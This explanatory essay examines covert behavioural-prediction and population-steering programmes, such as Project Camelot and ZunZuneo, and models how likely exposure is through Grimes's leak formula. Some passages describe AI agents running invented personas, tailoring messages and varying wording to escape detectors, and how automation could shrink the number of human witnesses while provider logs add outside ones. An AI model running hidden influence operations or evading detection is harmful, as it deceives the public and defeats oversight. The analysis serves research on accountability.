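# Covert programmes to predict or steer populations, and what happens when they are exposed

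## What these programmes are and how exposure is supposed to restrain them

A covert programme is one whose organisers hide its existence, sponsor or purpose from the people it studies or targets. Some aim at behavioural prediction, which means using data about individuals or groups to forecast what they will do. One example is Project Camelot, a US Army research project on the causes of revolt that became public in Chile in 1965. Others aim at population steering, or deliberately changing the opinions or behaviour of many people who do not know who is doing it or why. Some do both, such as the AI systems described in leaked files from the Chinese company GoLaxy.

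Outsiders learn of these programmes through leaks, thefts, legal filings, publications or detection. Many people expect such disclosure to restrain the programmes. For example, the US Congress began overseeing intelligence more closely after the press reported abuses in the 1970s. Whether disclosure does restrain a programme depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail.

### What counts as covert

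The word "covert" has a legal history, much of it American. In 1948 the US National Security Council's directive NSC 10/2 defined covert operations as those in which unauthorised people would see no sign of government responsibility and the government could "plausibly disclaim" it if the operation came out. Cormac and Aldrich's *Grey is the new black* (2018) traces the doctrine of plausible deniability to that directive. Current US law defines covert action as activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* lists intelligence collection among the exceptions. So an agency that secretly gathers data on a foreign population to forecast its behaviour may not be engaged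 in covert action under the statute. It is still running a covert programme in the wider sense, and so is a company that does the same on its own account.

Secrecy also comes in degrees. Cormac and Aldrich distinguish between whether a sponsor's role is apparent and whether the sponsor acknowledges it, which the American formula treats as one thing. In 1964, British officials called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove the government's involvement, and merely "deniable" if ministers could still get away with denying it in Parliament. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about one British operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen to send the people running it a Christmas card. A rival government can know about a programme that remains covert to the public it targets, and that public's knowledge is what matters here.

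Pollsters, advertisers and embassies also try to forecast or change what people do, often with the same statistical tools. Covert programmes differ in their concealment. People who answer a poll know they are doing so, an advertiser wants the audience to remember its name, and a government that practises public diplomacy addresses foreign publics in its own name. Commercial data collection is closer to being covert, since few customers read what they have agreed to, but the company does not hide its identity or its wish to sell things.

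ZunZuneo is a borderline case. It was a text-message social network for Cubans, paid for by USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Review of USAID's Cuban Civil Society Support Program* (2015), the grantee feared that the Cuban government would discover the American role and shut the network down, so it concealed who funded and owned the platform. Most of the messages carried sports and trivia. WBUR (2014), a Boston public radio station, reported that more than 40,000 subscribers did not know the US government was gathering their personal data. The Associated Press obtained planning documents for the network, and its story, which the Washington Examiner printed as *US secretly created 'Cuban Twitter' to stir unrest*, described a later stage in which operators would introduce political content to inspire "smart mobs", crowds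 that assemble at a moment's notice.

USAID denied that ZunZuneo was covert. In a blog post quoted by WUSF (2014), a Florida station, the agency wrote that it had to keep a low profile in countries that did not welcome it, but that "discreet does not equal covert". It had some grounds for saying so, since Congress had passed laws in support of democracy work in Cuba and the State Department had notified Congress in 2008 of the plan to spend the money. The inspector general's reviewers did not try to determine whether the programme met the statutory definition of covert action. By the wider definition it was covert even if Congress knew about it, because its subscribers did not know who sponsored it. It is harder to say whether it amounted to population steering, because the plan was to steer subscribers but the football results they received mostly did not do that.

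### How prediction and steering work

A prediction system runs in four steps. Analysts first collect data about people, such as survey answers, phone records, purchases and posts. They then fit a model by choosing numerical weights that make its output match known outcomes. Next, they apply the model to people whose behaviour they do not yet know to produce a forecast. Finally, someone acts on the forecast. Language-model simulations of survey participants, called synthetic respondents, could supply some of the data if they prove accurate enough.

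Suppose a government wants to know how many of a town's 8,000 adults will join a protest. A common model gives each person a score s, a weighted sum of facts such as age, district and past attendance, and turns it into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Analysts take the people whose behaviour at the last protest they know, fit the weights on some of them, test the model on the others, and then compute p for everyone else. The sum of the probabilities is the expected turnout, so 8,000 adults with an average p of 0.05 give an expected 400 protesters. That total can be nearly right even when a list of the people most likely to attend is mostly wrong, because errors about individuals partly cancel in the sum. A ministry can therefore use a much less accurate model to decide how many police to send than to decide whom to arrest.

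To steer a population, operators choose targets, make messages, deliver them through disguised sources, measure the response and adjust, then repeat the cycle. The disguise is often a persona account, which is a social media account under an invented identity, but it can also be a front company or a news site with no visible owner. A coordinated attempt to shape opinion while hiding its source is called an influence operation. It has many other names. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, count five terms that people often use interchangeably, from "disinformation" to "malinformation".

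Researchers divide the loop into more steps. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a campaign in ten phases: reconnaissance, narrative design, infrastructure, content production, laundering (relaying material from account to account), integration into ordinary conversations, amplification, absorption, adaptation and evaluation. Nimmo and Hutchins also use ten phases but start earlier, because operators need an internet address, an email account and probably a disguised profile before they can study anyone on social media. Setting these up leaves traces before any message goes out, which gives investigators their earliest chance to catch an operation.

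Measurement is easy inside a simulator. Olejnik and colleagues ran each simulated population twice, once with operators and once without, and defined the effect as the extra movement toward the campaign's goal:

effect = (change in average opinion with operators) − (change in average opinion without them)

Each design had 13 such pairs, with 10,000 simulated civilians and, in the active runs, 1,000 operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in public institutions fell by 0.336 points more with the campaign than without it. A second campaign, which tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, raised each by about 0.13 points. These figures don't measure how easily real people change their minds, and Olejnik and colleagues don't claim that they do. The researchers wrote the rule that changes a simulated civilian's opinion, which multiplies the persuasiveness of a post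 by the civilian's trust in its source and several other factors. Under this rule, a post has no effect on a civilian who has no trust in its source, which shows why, on the researchers' assumptions, a campaign would disguise where its posts come from.

Real operators have no second copy of the population to compare with. They can send two versions of a message to similar groups and count clicks, but clicks don't show whether anyone changed their mind. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran a large campaign on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the campaign's content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper argues that AI can remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. AI agents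 could keep up invented identities for long periods, tailor messages to each community, vary their wording to escape detectors and run very large numbers of small tests. Much of this is projection, and the harms the paper derives from it depend on how platforms and governments respond.

Prediction and steering join at the choice of targets. In the reconnaissance phase of *IO Factory* the operators draw up summaries of the population, its network and its susceptibility before they post anything, and an estimate of susceptibility is a forecast of who will respond. It is a different forecast from the one in the protest example. Operators who want people to stay at home on election day gain nothing from those who would have stayed at home anyway. For each person they need the difference that a message makes:

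gain = p(stays at home, given the message) − p(stays at home, given no message)

Operators then write to the people for whom they estimate a message will make the largest difference. Nobody can observe the same person both receiving and not receiving a message, so operators estimate the difference by sending messages to some people and not to others. Each round of steering therefore supplies data for the next forecast. A sponsor who ends the campaign and closes the persona accounts can still keep the profiles, which are much of what the programme built.

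### From knowledge to change

For exposure to restrain a programme, five things must happen: someone knows about the programme, someone discloses it, others verify the claim, an institution with power over the programme reacts, and the programme changes. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen about one time in six.

The chain starts with a witness, which is any person or organisation that holds evidence of the programme and is either outside the sponsor's control or able to defy it. Witnesses can include employees, contractors, social media platforms and model providers, the companies that run AI models and can see, limit or refuse their use. Most witnesses hold only part of the evidence. Nimmo and Hutchins observe that platforms tend to see the infrastructure behind an operation on their own service, while open-source researchers see its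 behaviour across many sites. A person who holds only one part may not realise that there is a programme at all. Those who do realise may keep quiet, and they have some reason to. Cormac and Aldrich cite a count in which Barack Obama's administration prosecuted twice as many whistleblowers under the Espionage Act of 1917 as all earlier administrations combined.

Verification also fails in subtler ways. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) uses a formal model to show how a government can weaken the inferences that outsiders draw from circumstantial evidence. The government pursues an ineffective public policy alongside the effective covert one, which gives observers an innocent explanation for the outcome. The paper's example is the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala. Flat denial can also work. Cormac and Aldrich note that mainstream Western outlets respectfully reported Moscow's denials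 of Russian military involvement in Ukraine, despite ample evidence of it.

Even a verified claim can restrain a programme only if some institution objects to what it reveals. That institution may be the sponsor's own legislature, a court, a platform or the host government (the government of the country whose population a foreign programme studies or targets). Stampnitzky, writing on the politics of exposure, disputes the common assumption that the meaning of revealed facts is obvious and that a well-meaning public will absorb them and act. On this account, exposure happens when people collectively come to see something differently, and the facts alone may not bring that about. After the Bay of Pigs, the failed CIA-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy was astounded to find his approval rating at 82 per cent.

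A company that finds persona accounts on its own platform is witness, verifier and powerful institution at once, so it can remove them without waiting for a scandal. Nimmo and Hutchins argue that blocking any one step in an operation disrupts at least part of it.

Scholars disagree about how much sponsors fear exposure. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argue that modern communications make exposure likelier and that leaders therefore choose covert action less often. Cormac and Aldrich object that this treats secrecy as more or less all or nothing, and argue that leaders can benefit from an open secret because it lets them show resolve without having to answer for anything. Most of their examples are secret wars, however, and a guerrilla army can go on fighting after newspapers have named its sponsor. A persona account loses most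 of its use once readers know it is false, so exposure ought to harm a steering programme more. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome discovery, since news of manipulation can spread as much confusion as the manipulation itself.

### Telling whether a constraint binds

A constraint is binding if it changes what a programme does, and not only its name, budget line or secrecy level. The test is what the programme was doing a year after exposure. If the same people were collecting the same data on the same population under a new title, the constraint did not bind. If the collection had stopped and no successor had taken it up, it may have. A year is a compromise between checking too early and too late. A sponsor may suspend work during an inquiry, so a check after one month would give exposure too much credit, and after ten years elections, budgets and new technology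 will also have affected the programme.

The test also has to cover whether the programme was still running when it was exposed. ZunZuneo was not running in April 2015, a year after the Associated Press published its story, but the USAID Office of Inspector General found that the project had already ended in August 2012 because it lacked the money to continue. The test also cannot detect the deterrence that Joseph and Poznansky describe, because there is no programme to check when a leader decides not to start one.

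Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the chain. Theory can show how the odds of a leak grow with the number of people who know about a programme. Archives hold what officials wrote to one another at the time. Official inquiries can often compel testimony within their remit. Leaked company files describe plans and capabilities, but they also contain a lot of sales talk. Outside observers can document what an operation did, but seldom why. Experiments measure how well prediction and persuasion work under controlled conditions. Researchers use surveys and natural experiments to measure how the public responds to news of these programmes.

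All of this evidence relies on programmes that were exposed. Cormac and Aldrich point out that some operations have undoubtedly never surfaced because their sponsors kept them secret. Theorists calibrate their models on known leaks, experimenters imitate known techniques, and survey researchers ask about scandals that people have heard of. The undiscovered programmes probably involve fewer people and leave fewer traces than the known ones. The known cases therefore make exposure look more likely than it is, and nobody knows how many programmes there have been.

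## Theory: how likely a secret programme is to leak

The more people who know about a covert programme, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings, by working out how long so many people could have kept quiet. The formula applies equally well to real programmes. The main difficulty is estimating how often an insider leaks, because there is very little evidence on this.

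### The formula

Suppose that N people know about a programme and that each has the same probability p of leaking it in any one year, on purpose or by mistake. One person stays silent for the year with probability 1 − p. If the N people act independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one leaks is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as a hazard, which is the rate at which a secret that has lasted so far comes out. To get from this rate to the chance of exposure over several years, divide the period into very short intervals of length dt. In each interval, a secret that is still intact survives with probability 1 − φ dt. Multiplying the survival chances for all the intervals gives exp(−∫φ dt), and the chance of exposure is the remainder:

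L = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over time, so N can change as people join or die. If N stays the same for t years, the formula becomes L = 1 − exp(−φt).

When N × p is small, φ is almost equal to it. The chance of exposure then depends on the total person-years that people hold the secret, so 300 people who keep it for ten years run about the same risk as 3,000 people who keep it for one. Former staff count too, because they still know the secret. If a programme with 300 posts replaces 30 people a year, after ten years 600 people know about it and have held the secret for a total of 4,500 person-years, compared with 3,000 if only time in post is counted.

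Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders. He also assumes that a single leak is enough to end a conspiracy.

### Estimating the leak rate

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that had come out. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency's collection of internet users' data, which the contractor Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades without properly treating them. The third was the use of unsound methods at the FBI's forensic laboratory, which had helped convict innocent people. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the laboratory, exposed them.

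For each case Grimes assumed that, by the time the secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives a lower bound:

p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People counted (N) | Years to exposure (t) | Yearly leak probability (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
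| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The head counts are crude. The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. For the Public Health Service, Grimes used a recent count of 6,700 officers because he could not find historical figures. He chose high counts on purpose, because a larger N gives a smaller p. That makes conspirators look better at keeping secrets, and he wanted to show that huge conspiracies would fail even then. For the same reason he used the lowest of the three values of p, 4.09 in a million, and ignored the highest, which is 60 times larger.

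With the lowest value, 30,000 insiders have a yearly hazard of about 0.115. Over ten years that gives L = 1 − exp(−1.15), or about 68%. With 300 insiders the hazard is about 0.0012 and the chance of exposure over ten years is about 1.2%. The result changes greatly if p is as high as it was in the FBI case:

| People who know | Exposed within ten years, p = 4.09 in a million | Exposed within ten years, p = 245 in a million |
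|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 51% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 7% |

The 68% follows from an assumption Grimes made about PRISM, so it is less informative than it looks. His N for PRISM was also 30,000, and he assumed the programme had an even chance of being exposed within six years. The 68% extends that assumption to ten years.

The table also seems to conflict with Grimes's main claim that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". At his preferred p, a constant group of 1,000 would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. His claim depends on a much stricter standard, which allows a conspiracy no more than a 5% chance of exposure. A group of 1,000 exceeds that limit in under 13 years.

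### The correction and what it left alone

Three days after the paper appeared, a commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of Grimes's curves for the chance of exposure rose and then fell. A cumulative probability cannot fall, because nobody can make an exposed plot secret again. Grimes had multiplied the current hazard by the total time elapsed, when he should have added up the hazard as it changed. In effect, he treated a group that had shrunk from 5,000 people to 2,500 as if it had always had 2,500.

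*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the multiplication with the integral given above. The difference is large for groups that shrink. For 5,000 conspirators with a p of 5 in a million, half of whom disappear every ten years, the chance of exposure under the original equation peaked at 12% after 14 years and then declined. Under the corrected equation, it keeps rising and levels off at about 30%. Grimes's main results didn't change, since they all assumed a constant number of conspirators.

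In the same thread, a commenter posting as mjrobbins argued that without the faulty part the paper was just a standard probability curve with unsupportable numbers in it. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that applying old mathematics to a new problem is ordinary science, and that three estimates of p were better than none. Bauch makes the stronger case on novelty, but novelty doesn't affect whether the formula works, and the complaint about the numbers is much more serious.

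The corrected formula also behaves oddly for very large groups. Since φ is a probability, it can never exceed 1 per year, so no group can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than about three years. In the 2016 paper, 714,000 drug company employees hiding a cure for cancer would take 3.17 years to reach that level. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used almost the same p but counted in weeks, and found that 886,640 drug company employees would take only 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit, which hardly affects programmes of a few hundred people because their hazard is far below 1 whether measured per year or per week.

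### How far the leak rate can be trusted

Nobody knows how many people knew about PRISM. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that it may have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, the same calculation gives a p of 409 in a million, and a programme with 300 insiders has a 68% chance of exposure over ten years, rather than the 1.2% implied by Grimes's p. A low p suited Grimes's purpose because he wanted to be generous to conspirators, but using it to judge how safe a small programme is from exposure errs towards underestimating the risk.

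Grimes's choice of cases has the opposite effect, making his estimate of p too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated p only from secrets that came out, with no way to count those that did not. If 100 programmes each had 300 insiders and a true p of 4.09 in a million, about one of them would come out over ten years. A researcher who saw only that one, exposed after six years, and followed Grimes's method would conclude that p was 409 in a million, 100 times too high.

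Grimes concedes that his sample may be biased, but thinks that for most conspiracies p is probably higher than his estimate, since even small ones such as Watergate came out fast. But Watergate is also a secret that came out, so it can't show whether he is right. An error in the head count could make p 100 times too low, and the selection of cases could make it 100 times too high. The formula is useful for showing how risk changes with N, but it gives a poor estimate of how large the risk is.

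Hagen also disputes the dates of the Tuskegee study. Grimes counted from 1947, arguing that the study became unethical once doctors had penicillin to offer. But the Public Health Service had deceived the men since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years, not 25. Using 40 years lowers p to 2.6 in a million and the 68% for 30,000 insiders to about 53%. Hagen overstates the problem, however, by treating the case as proof that Grimes's analysis is invalid because thousands of people could have exposed the secret and it still lasted four decades. Even at Grimes's own p, a group of 6,700 has about a one in three chance of keeping a secret that long.

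### Insiders are not all alike

Grimes gives everyone the same yearly probability of leaking, p, although insiders differ in what they know, what they can prove and how much they object. If each person has their own probability, the yearly hazard is roughly the sum of them, so one person with a 1% yearly chance of leaking adds as much risk as about 2,400 people at Grimes's rate. An average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a programme with a few hundred staff, where one unhappy employee could account for most of it.

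It is also hard to say who belongs in N. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, points out that people can work on a conspiracy without realising that it is one. Others find out without taking part. Whitehurst exposed fraud he had not committed, and Peter Buxtun, who revealed the Tuskegee study, was a worried Public Health Service employee, not one of the study's researchers. Hagen concludes that N should be the number of people in a position to find out, and doubts that anyone can measure it. A staff list would have been a poor guide to who could learn of Project Camelot, a small, unclassified programme that leaked within months.

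One leak does not always end a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but according to Hagen little came of it. Before Buxtun succeeded, a group that included Bill Jenkins, another Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial condemning the Tuskegee study to the New York Times and the Washington Post, without result. It would be more accurate to treat p as the chance that someone speaks multiplied by the chance that others then believe them. If only one leak in ten convinces anyone, the effective p is a tenth of the rate at which people talk.

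### Why governments leak

In Grimes's model, insiders leak at random. Legal scholars and political scientists who study the US government say that some leaks are deliberate and serve the people in charge.

*The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) starts from a gap between what American leaders say about leaks and what they do. Every modern president has condemned leaking, and the Espionage Act of 1917 makes much of it a crime. Yet in the Act's first 96 years, the government prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media. Leaks are common. A Senate committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. In a survey of current and former senior officials in the mid-1980s, 42% said they had felt it appropriate to leak to the press at least once.

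Even if each of those officials had leaked only once in a 20-year career, about 2.1% of everyone surveyed would have leaked in a typical year. That is more than 5,000 times Grimes's lowest p. However, the survey covered leaks of any kind, including those meant to test reactions to a policy or flatter a reporter, while Grimes's p refers only to the exposure of one particular secret.

Pozen argues that officials tolerate leaks because they use leaks themselves. A "plant" is a disclosure that leaders authorise but do not admit to. A "pleak" is Pozen's word for one with partial or unclear authorisation. Both let a government tell the public or a foreign power something without having to answer for it. If prosecutors punished every real leak, readers could tell that any unpunished leak was a plant, and plants would stop working. So, Pozen argues, leaders keep enforcement lax and rely on informal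 sanctions to keep most leaks within tolerable limits.

Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that the government leaves seriously damaging leaks unpunished in order to disguise the stories it plants. Experienced observers can often recognise a planted story by asking whose interests it serves, so tolerating real leaks does little to hide it. Sagar thinks the government wants to stop damaging leaks but can't. If prosecutors routinely demanded reporters' records, sources would take their material to publishers abroad. Lie detectors are an unreliable way to find leakers. Enforcement also draws political criticism. When the Justice Department seized Associated Press phone records after a story about an Al-Qaeda bomb plot, the newspaper industry condemned the department rather than the story.

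Pozen's theory best explains leaks by senior officials, which by his account are most leaks. But a minister's wish to test public opinion is seldom the reason a covert programme becomes public. The disclosures that matter here are more like those of Whitehurst and Buxtun. They come from junior officials, whom Pozen accepts informal sanctions do little to restrain, and Sagar's explanation of them is more convincing. On either account, p depends on a country's politics as well as its officials' consciences. It would fall if leaders no longer found leaks useful, or if the press became too weak to protect leakers. Grimes's three cases all come from the United States, so his estimate of p may not apply to a country where the press is weak or the state readily prosecutes leakers.

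In his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar asks how far a democracy should rely on leaks to control what its government does in secret. Judges and legislators often lack the information to challenge a claim that something must stay secret, so they tend to defer to it, according to the book summary on Georgetown University's GIWPS page. Members of Congress who receive secret briefings also cannot lawfully make them public, according to the CIA's review of the book. Congress is much more effective once a leak has given it something to investigate. But people who fear retaliation leak anonymously, and readers then struggle to tell a public-spirited disclosure from a partisan one. According to the bookseller Powell's, Sagar concludes that the public should tolerate leaks but treat them with suspicion. Leaks can therefore act as a check only if someone in the programme is willing to take a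 personal risk.

### Whether AI means fewer witnesses or more

Covert programmes have needed people to translate, write, analyse and run accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI systems to run invented identities. If AI takes over this and the other work, fewer people need to know about a programme. If automation cut a programme from 300 people to 30, its chance of exposure over ten years would fall from 1.2% to 0.12% at Grimes's lowest p, and from 51% to 7% at his highest. Grimes thought that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people are involved, rather than because those people are unusually discreet.

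Automation could lower p as well. A sponsor who needs 30 people can be choosier than one who needs 300, and the 30 may share the sponsor's aims. The survey that Pozen cites is a reason for some caution, since it indicates that senior people leak a good deal. But they mostly leak for their own purposes, which may not include exposing a programme they run.

Grimes's formula does not account for people who are asked to join a programme and refuse. If 1% of those approached refuse on principle, a sponsor filling 300 posts will get about three refusals, and one filling 30 will probably get none. The sponsor can replace people who refuse, but they have learned something about the programme and have a reason to object to it, so their p is probably much higher than that of people who accepted. With automation, the sponsor never has to approach most of these people. An AI model may also refuse a task,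 but this exposes nothing unless someone outside the programme learns of it.

The opposing argument is that AI systems bring in new witnesses. A sponsor who rents a model sends its instructions to the model provider, and one who rents computers depends on a cloud host. Some providers look for misuse and publish what they find. Their investigators have no loyalty to the sponsor, and exposing a programme costs them far less than it costs an employee who might go to prison. They do not fit easily into N, because Grimes excluded discovery by outsiders. It is simpler to give them a hazard of their own, h, which is the yearly rate at which an outside company finds the programme and reports it:

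L = 1 − exp(−∫(φ + h) dt)

From this we can calculate how likely outside witnesses must be to expose the programme to make up for the lost insiders. Cutting a programme from 300 people to 30 lowers φ by about 0.001 a year at Grimes's lowest p and by about 0.06 at his highest. A provider more than makes up for the 270 missing insiders if its chance of exposing the programme each year is above about one in 900 in the first case, or one in 16 in the second. Nobody has measured h for programmes of this kind, and it can't be estimated from the published reports because they cover only the operations that providers found.

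AI systems can also leave better evidence. A provider's logs may record what operators asked for and what the model produced, which is much harder to dismiss than one person's recollection. Pozen notes that the three most famous American leaks all consisted of documents in bulk, such as the 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A small staff has fewer potential leakers, but if they have access to complete logs, each could prove more and do similar damage to a programme. Logs help expose a programme only if someone willing to disclose them can read them and recognise what they show.

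The risk of exposure therefore depends heavily on whose machines the programme runs on. With a rented model, even a modest h can add more risk than a large cut in staff removes. If h were 5% a year, a programme with 30 insiders would have at least a 39% chance of exposure over ten years. A state or company that runs its own model on its own computers has no outside provider to watch it. Its operations may still leave traces on social media platforms, but if they do not, only its few current staff and its former staff can expose it.

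## Archives: Project Camelot, exposed in Chile in 1965

Project Camelot was a US Army plan to predict revolutions in developing countries and work out how governments could prevent them. It became a scandal in Chile in June 1965, and the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, cancelled it on 8 July. Few exposed programmes have left so many documents. The Chilean Chamber of Deputies published the results of its inquiry, and letters, cables and memos survive in American archives. In *Counterinsurgency on Contract*, the historian Rohde (2007) used the American records to show that what the Army told its researchers after the cancellation was very different from what McNamara's announcement implied.

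### The plan

The Army gave the work to the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), which it funded at American University in Washington. *Project Camelot* (Sztankai, 2024) reports that SORO's research on foreign populations emphasised their psychological weak points and ways to exploit them. Camelot's official title was "Methods for Predicting and Influencing Social Change and Internal War Potential". Its budget was $4 million to $6 million over three to four years. SORO estimated that the work would take 140 professional man-years, or about 40 people working full time for three and a half years. Rohde calls Camelot the biggest social science project planned in the United States since the Second World War.

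In December 1964, SORO sent scholars a description of its aims. The text appears in *Project Camelot and Chile*, a collection of documents and book excerpts. Researchers would find ways to assess a country's potential for internal war, identify what its government could do to reduce that potential, and judge whether anyone could collect the information needed for both tasks. SORO hoped to produce an early warning system for revolutions and a set of tested procedures for averting them.

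In the first year, the researchers would build a model from existing theories of conflict. They relied most on the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who separated the preconditions of a revolution, such as deep social divisions, from the precipitants that set it off, such as the formation of a rebel group. They would then test their hypotheses against 21 internal wars since 1940, from Argentina's revolution of 1943 to Turkey's military coup of 1960. They would spend the last two years on detailed studies of five countries that seemed at risk. By February 1965 the likely choices were Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela. Finally, they would apply the revised model to a single country to see how well it predicted events there.

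That last stage would have been a weak test of the model, because one country provides only one outcome. If the model had given that country a 30% chance of revolution, neither outcome could have shown the forecast to be right or wrong. Analysts who forecast who will join a protest, by contrast, can check their model on thousands of people.

The team also planned to measure discontent. Navarro (2010), in *El debate sobre el financiamiento externo a las Ciencias Sociales latinoamericanas*, summarises the full research plan from the Chilean Chamber's report. The researchers would compare what a country's institutions were supposed to do with what they did, and survey people about what they expected of those in authority. Their central hypothesis was that internal conflict became more likely as people's unmet expectations grew. An appendix by the sociologist James Coleman covered ways to simulate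 a revolt mathematically, although Navarro says Coleman took no part in the project itself.

Camelot was therefore mainly a prediction project, meant to guide later action by governments and armies. Several of its staff believed it would reduce violence. One of them, Robert Boguslaw, called it an attempt to find "nonmilitary and nonviolent solutions to international problems". SORO told the Army in its internal task statement that the results would help plan "advisory and assistance operations" in developing countries. The staff may have been sincere, but they could not control how the Army used their model.

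### How the sponsor came out

Camelot was unclassified, and SORO told the scholars it approached in December 1964 that the Army and the Defense Department supported it. It became covert in Chile because Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Chilean academics that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying for it. Nutini was going to Chile on other business and had arranged with SORO to find out whether research there was feasible. Rohde could not establish why he lied, but suggests he may have wanted to look important or to avoid the attacks that the Army's name would bring.

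Accounts differ on whether the Army wanted to study Chile. Hernández Romero writes in *La polémica del Proyecto Camelot en Chile* (2020) that the Defense Department had proposed research there, but SORO's planning documents do not list Chile among the countries to study. Diuguid, an American reporter who drew on interviews in Santiago and the Chamber's documents, concludes in *A Year After Camelot* (1966) that Chile was never a serious candidate. Navarro thinks the approach to Chile may have come more from Nutini, who had offered to sound out colleagues for a fee, than from SORO's plans.

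Nutini was unlucky that Rex Hopper, the sociologist directing Camelot, had also invited Johan Galtung, a Norwegian conflict specialist who had just begun teaching in Santiago. On 8 April 1965 Galtung received a letter from Hopper, with papers in which SORO named the Army as sponsor. Galtung told Navarro in 2009 that a secretary had put the most revealing page in the envelope by mistake. That is possible, but SORO was openly telling other scholars much the same thing.

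Galtung refused the invitation on 22 April because he thought the project leaned heavily towards military intervention and treated Latin Americans as objects of study. He wrote that the Army's money was not his reason. *Unveiling Cold War Dynamics in Latin America* (Semboloni and Toledo, 2024) reports his further objection that nobody was proposing to study the conditions in which Latin American countries might intervene in the United States. Grimes's leak formula leaves out witnesses like Galtung, who are asked to join a programme and refuse.

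He had already begun showing the papers to colleagues. On 23 April one of them, Edmundo Fuenzalida, confronted Nutini at a meeting at the University of Chile. Nutini replied that he too had been deceived and would leave the project, and the Chileans agreed that nobody should take part. Six days later Nutini returned to the office of Raúl Urzúa, head of sociology at the Catholic University, still looking for support.

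For nearly five weeks after the meeting, the scholars said nothing in public. Navarro's interviews suggest they feared the consequences for their field. Chilean social science was young and depended on foreign money, and a scandal could discredit it, invite political interference and frighten off funders. Galtung gave a less flattering explanation in a letter to Chile's Interior Ministry. He suspected that some colleagues wanted the high salaries and closeness to American power. He wrote that others on the left had talked of taking the money and sabotaging the project from within.

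The project became public in stages, starting on 27 May, when Eduardo Hamuy, a sociologist at the University of Chile, described it in a lecture. A few days later Galtung passed the papers to the finance minister, Sergio Molina, who was also a dean at the university. Nutini had given Urzúa the complete research plan, which was about 100 pages long, and Urzúa gave it to the editor of *El Siglo*, the Communist Party's daily. The editor told Navarro that three photographers copied it in three hours. On 12 June the paper ran the front-page headline "Yanquis estudian invasión a Chile" (Yankees study invasion of Chile).

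### The reaction in Chile

The left-wing press was small. According to figures Navarro cites, *El Siglo* and *Última Hora* together printed about 55,000 copies a day, while papers tied to the right or the governing party printed more than 530,000. *El Mercurio*, the largest daily, covered the affair only five times in two months. The story spread anyway, probably because *El Siglo* had the plan itself and others could check its contents.

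Some accusations went well beyond the evidence. The plan contained no invasion. Jorge Montes, a Communist deputy, told the Chamber that the United States was already using Camelot as a cover for espionage in Chile and eight other countries, although SORO had not begun to collect data anywhere. He was right about the project's sponsor and political purpose. The Chamber appointed a special commission, which reported in December 1965. According to Semboloni and Toledo's summary, the commission found that Camelot looked scientific but was not, and that its methods were closer to espionage. The commission also proposed a body to oversee social researchers in Chile.

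By May 1966, when Diuguid published his account, Chile had imposed no such control and American academics were still coming and going. Survey research had suffered more, as pollsters found that many more people refused to answer, especially the better educated. Mario Planet, who ran the University of Chile's journalism school, cancelled an opinion survey when early checks suggested that the public would not cooperate. The American scholar Kalman Silvert was surveying 5,000 pupils at church schools, and at one point he could continue only because the archbishop's office wrote to their parents.

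In August 1965 Hamuy polled Chileans about the affair. Only 16% had heard of Camelot, but they were the most educated 16%, and all of them condemned it. They were also the people researchers most needed as colleagues, officials and informants.

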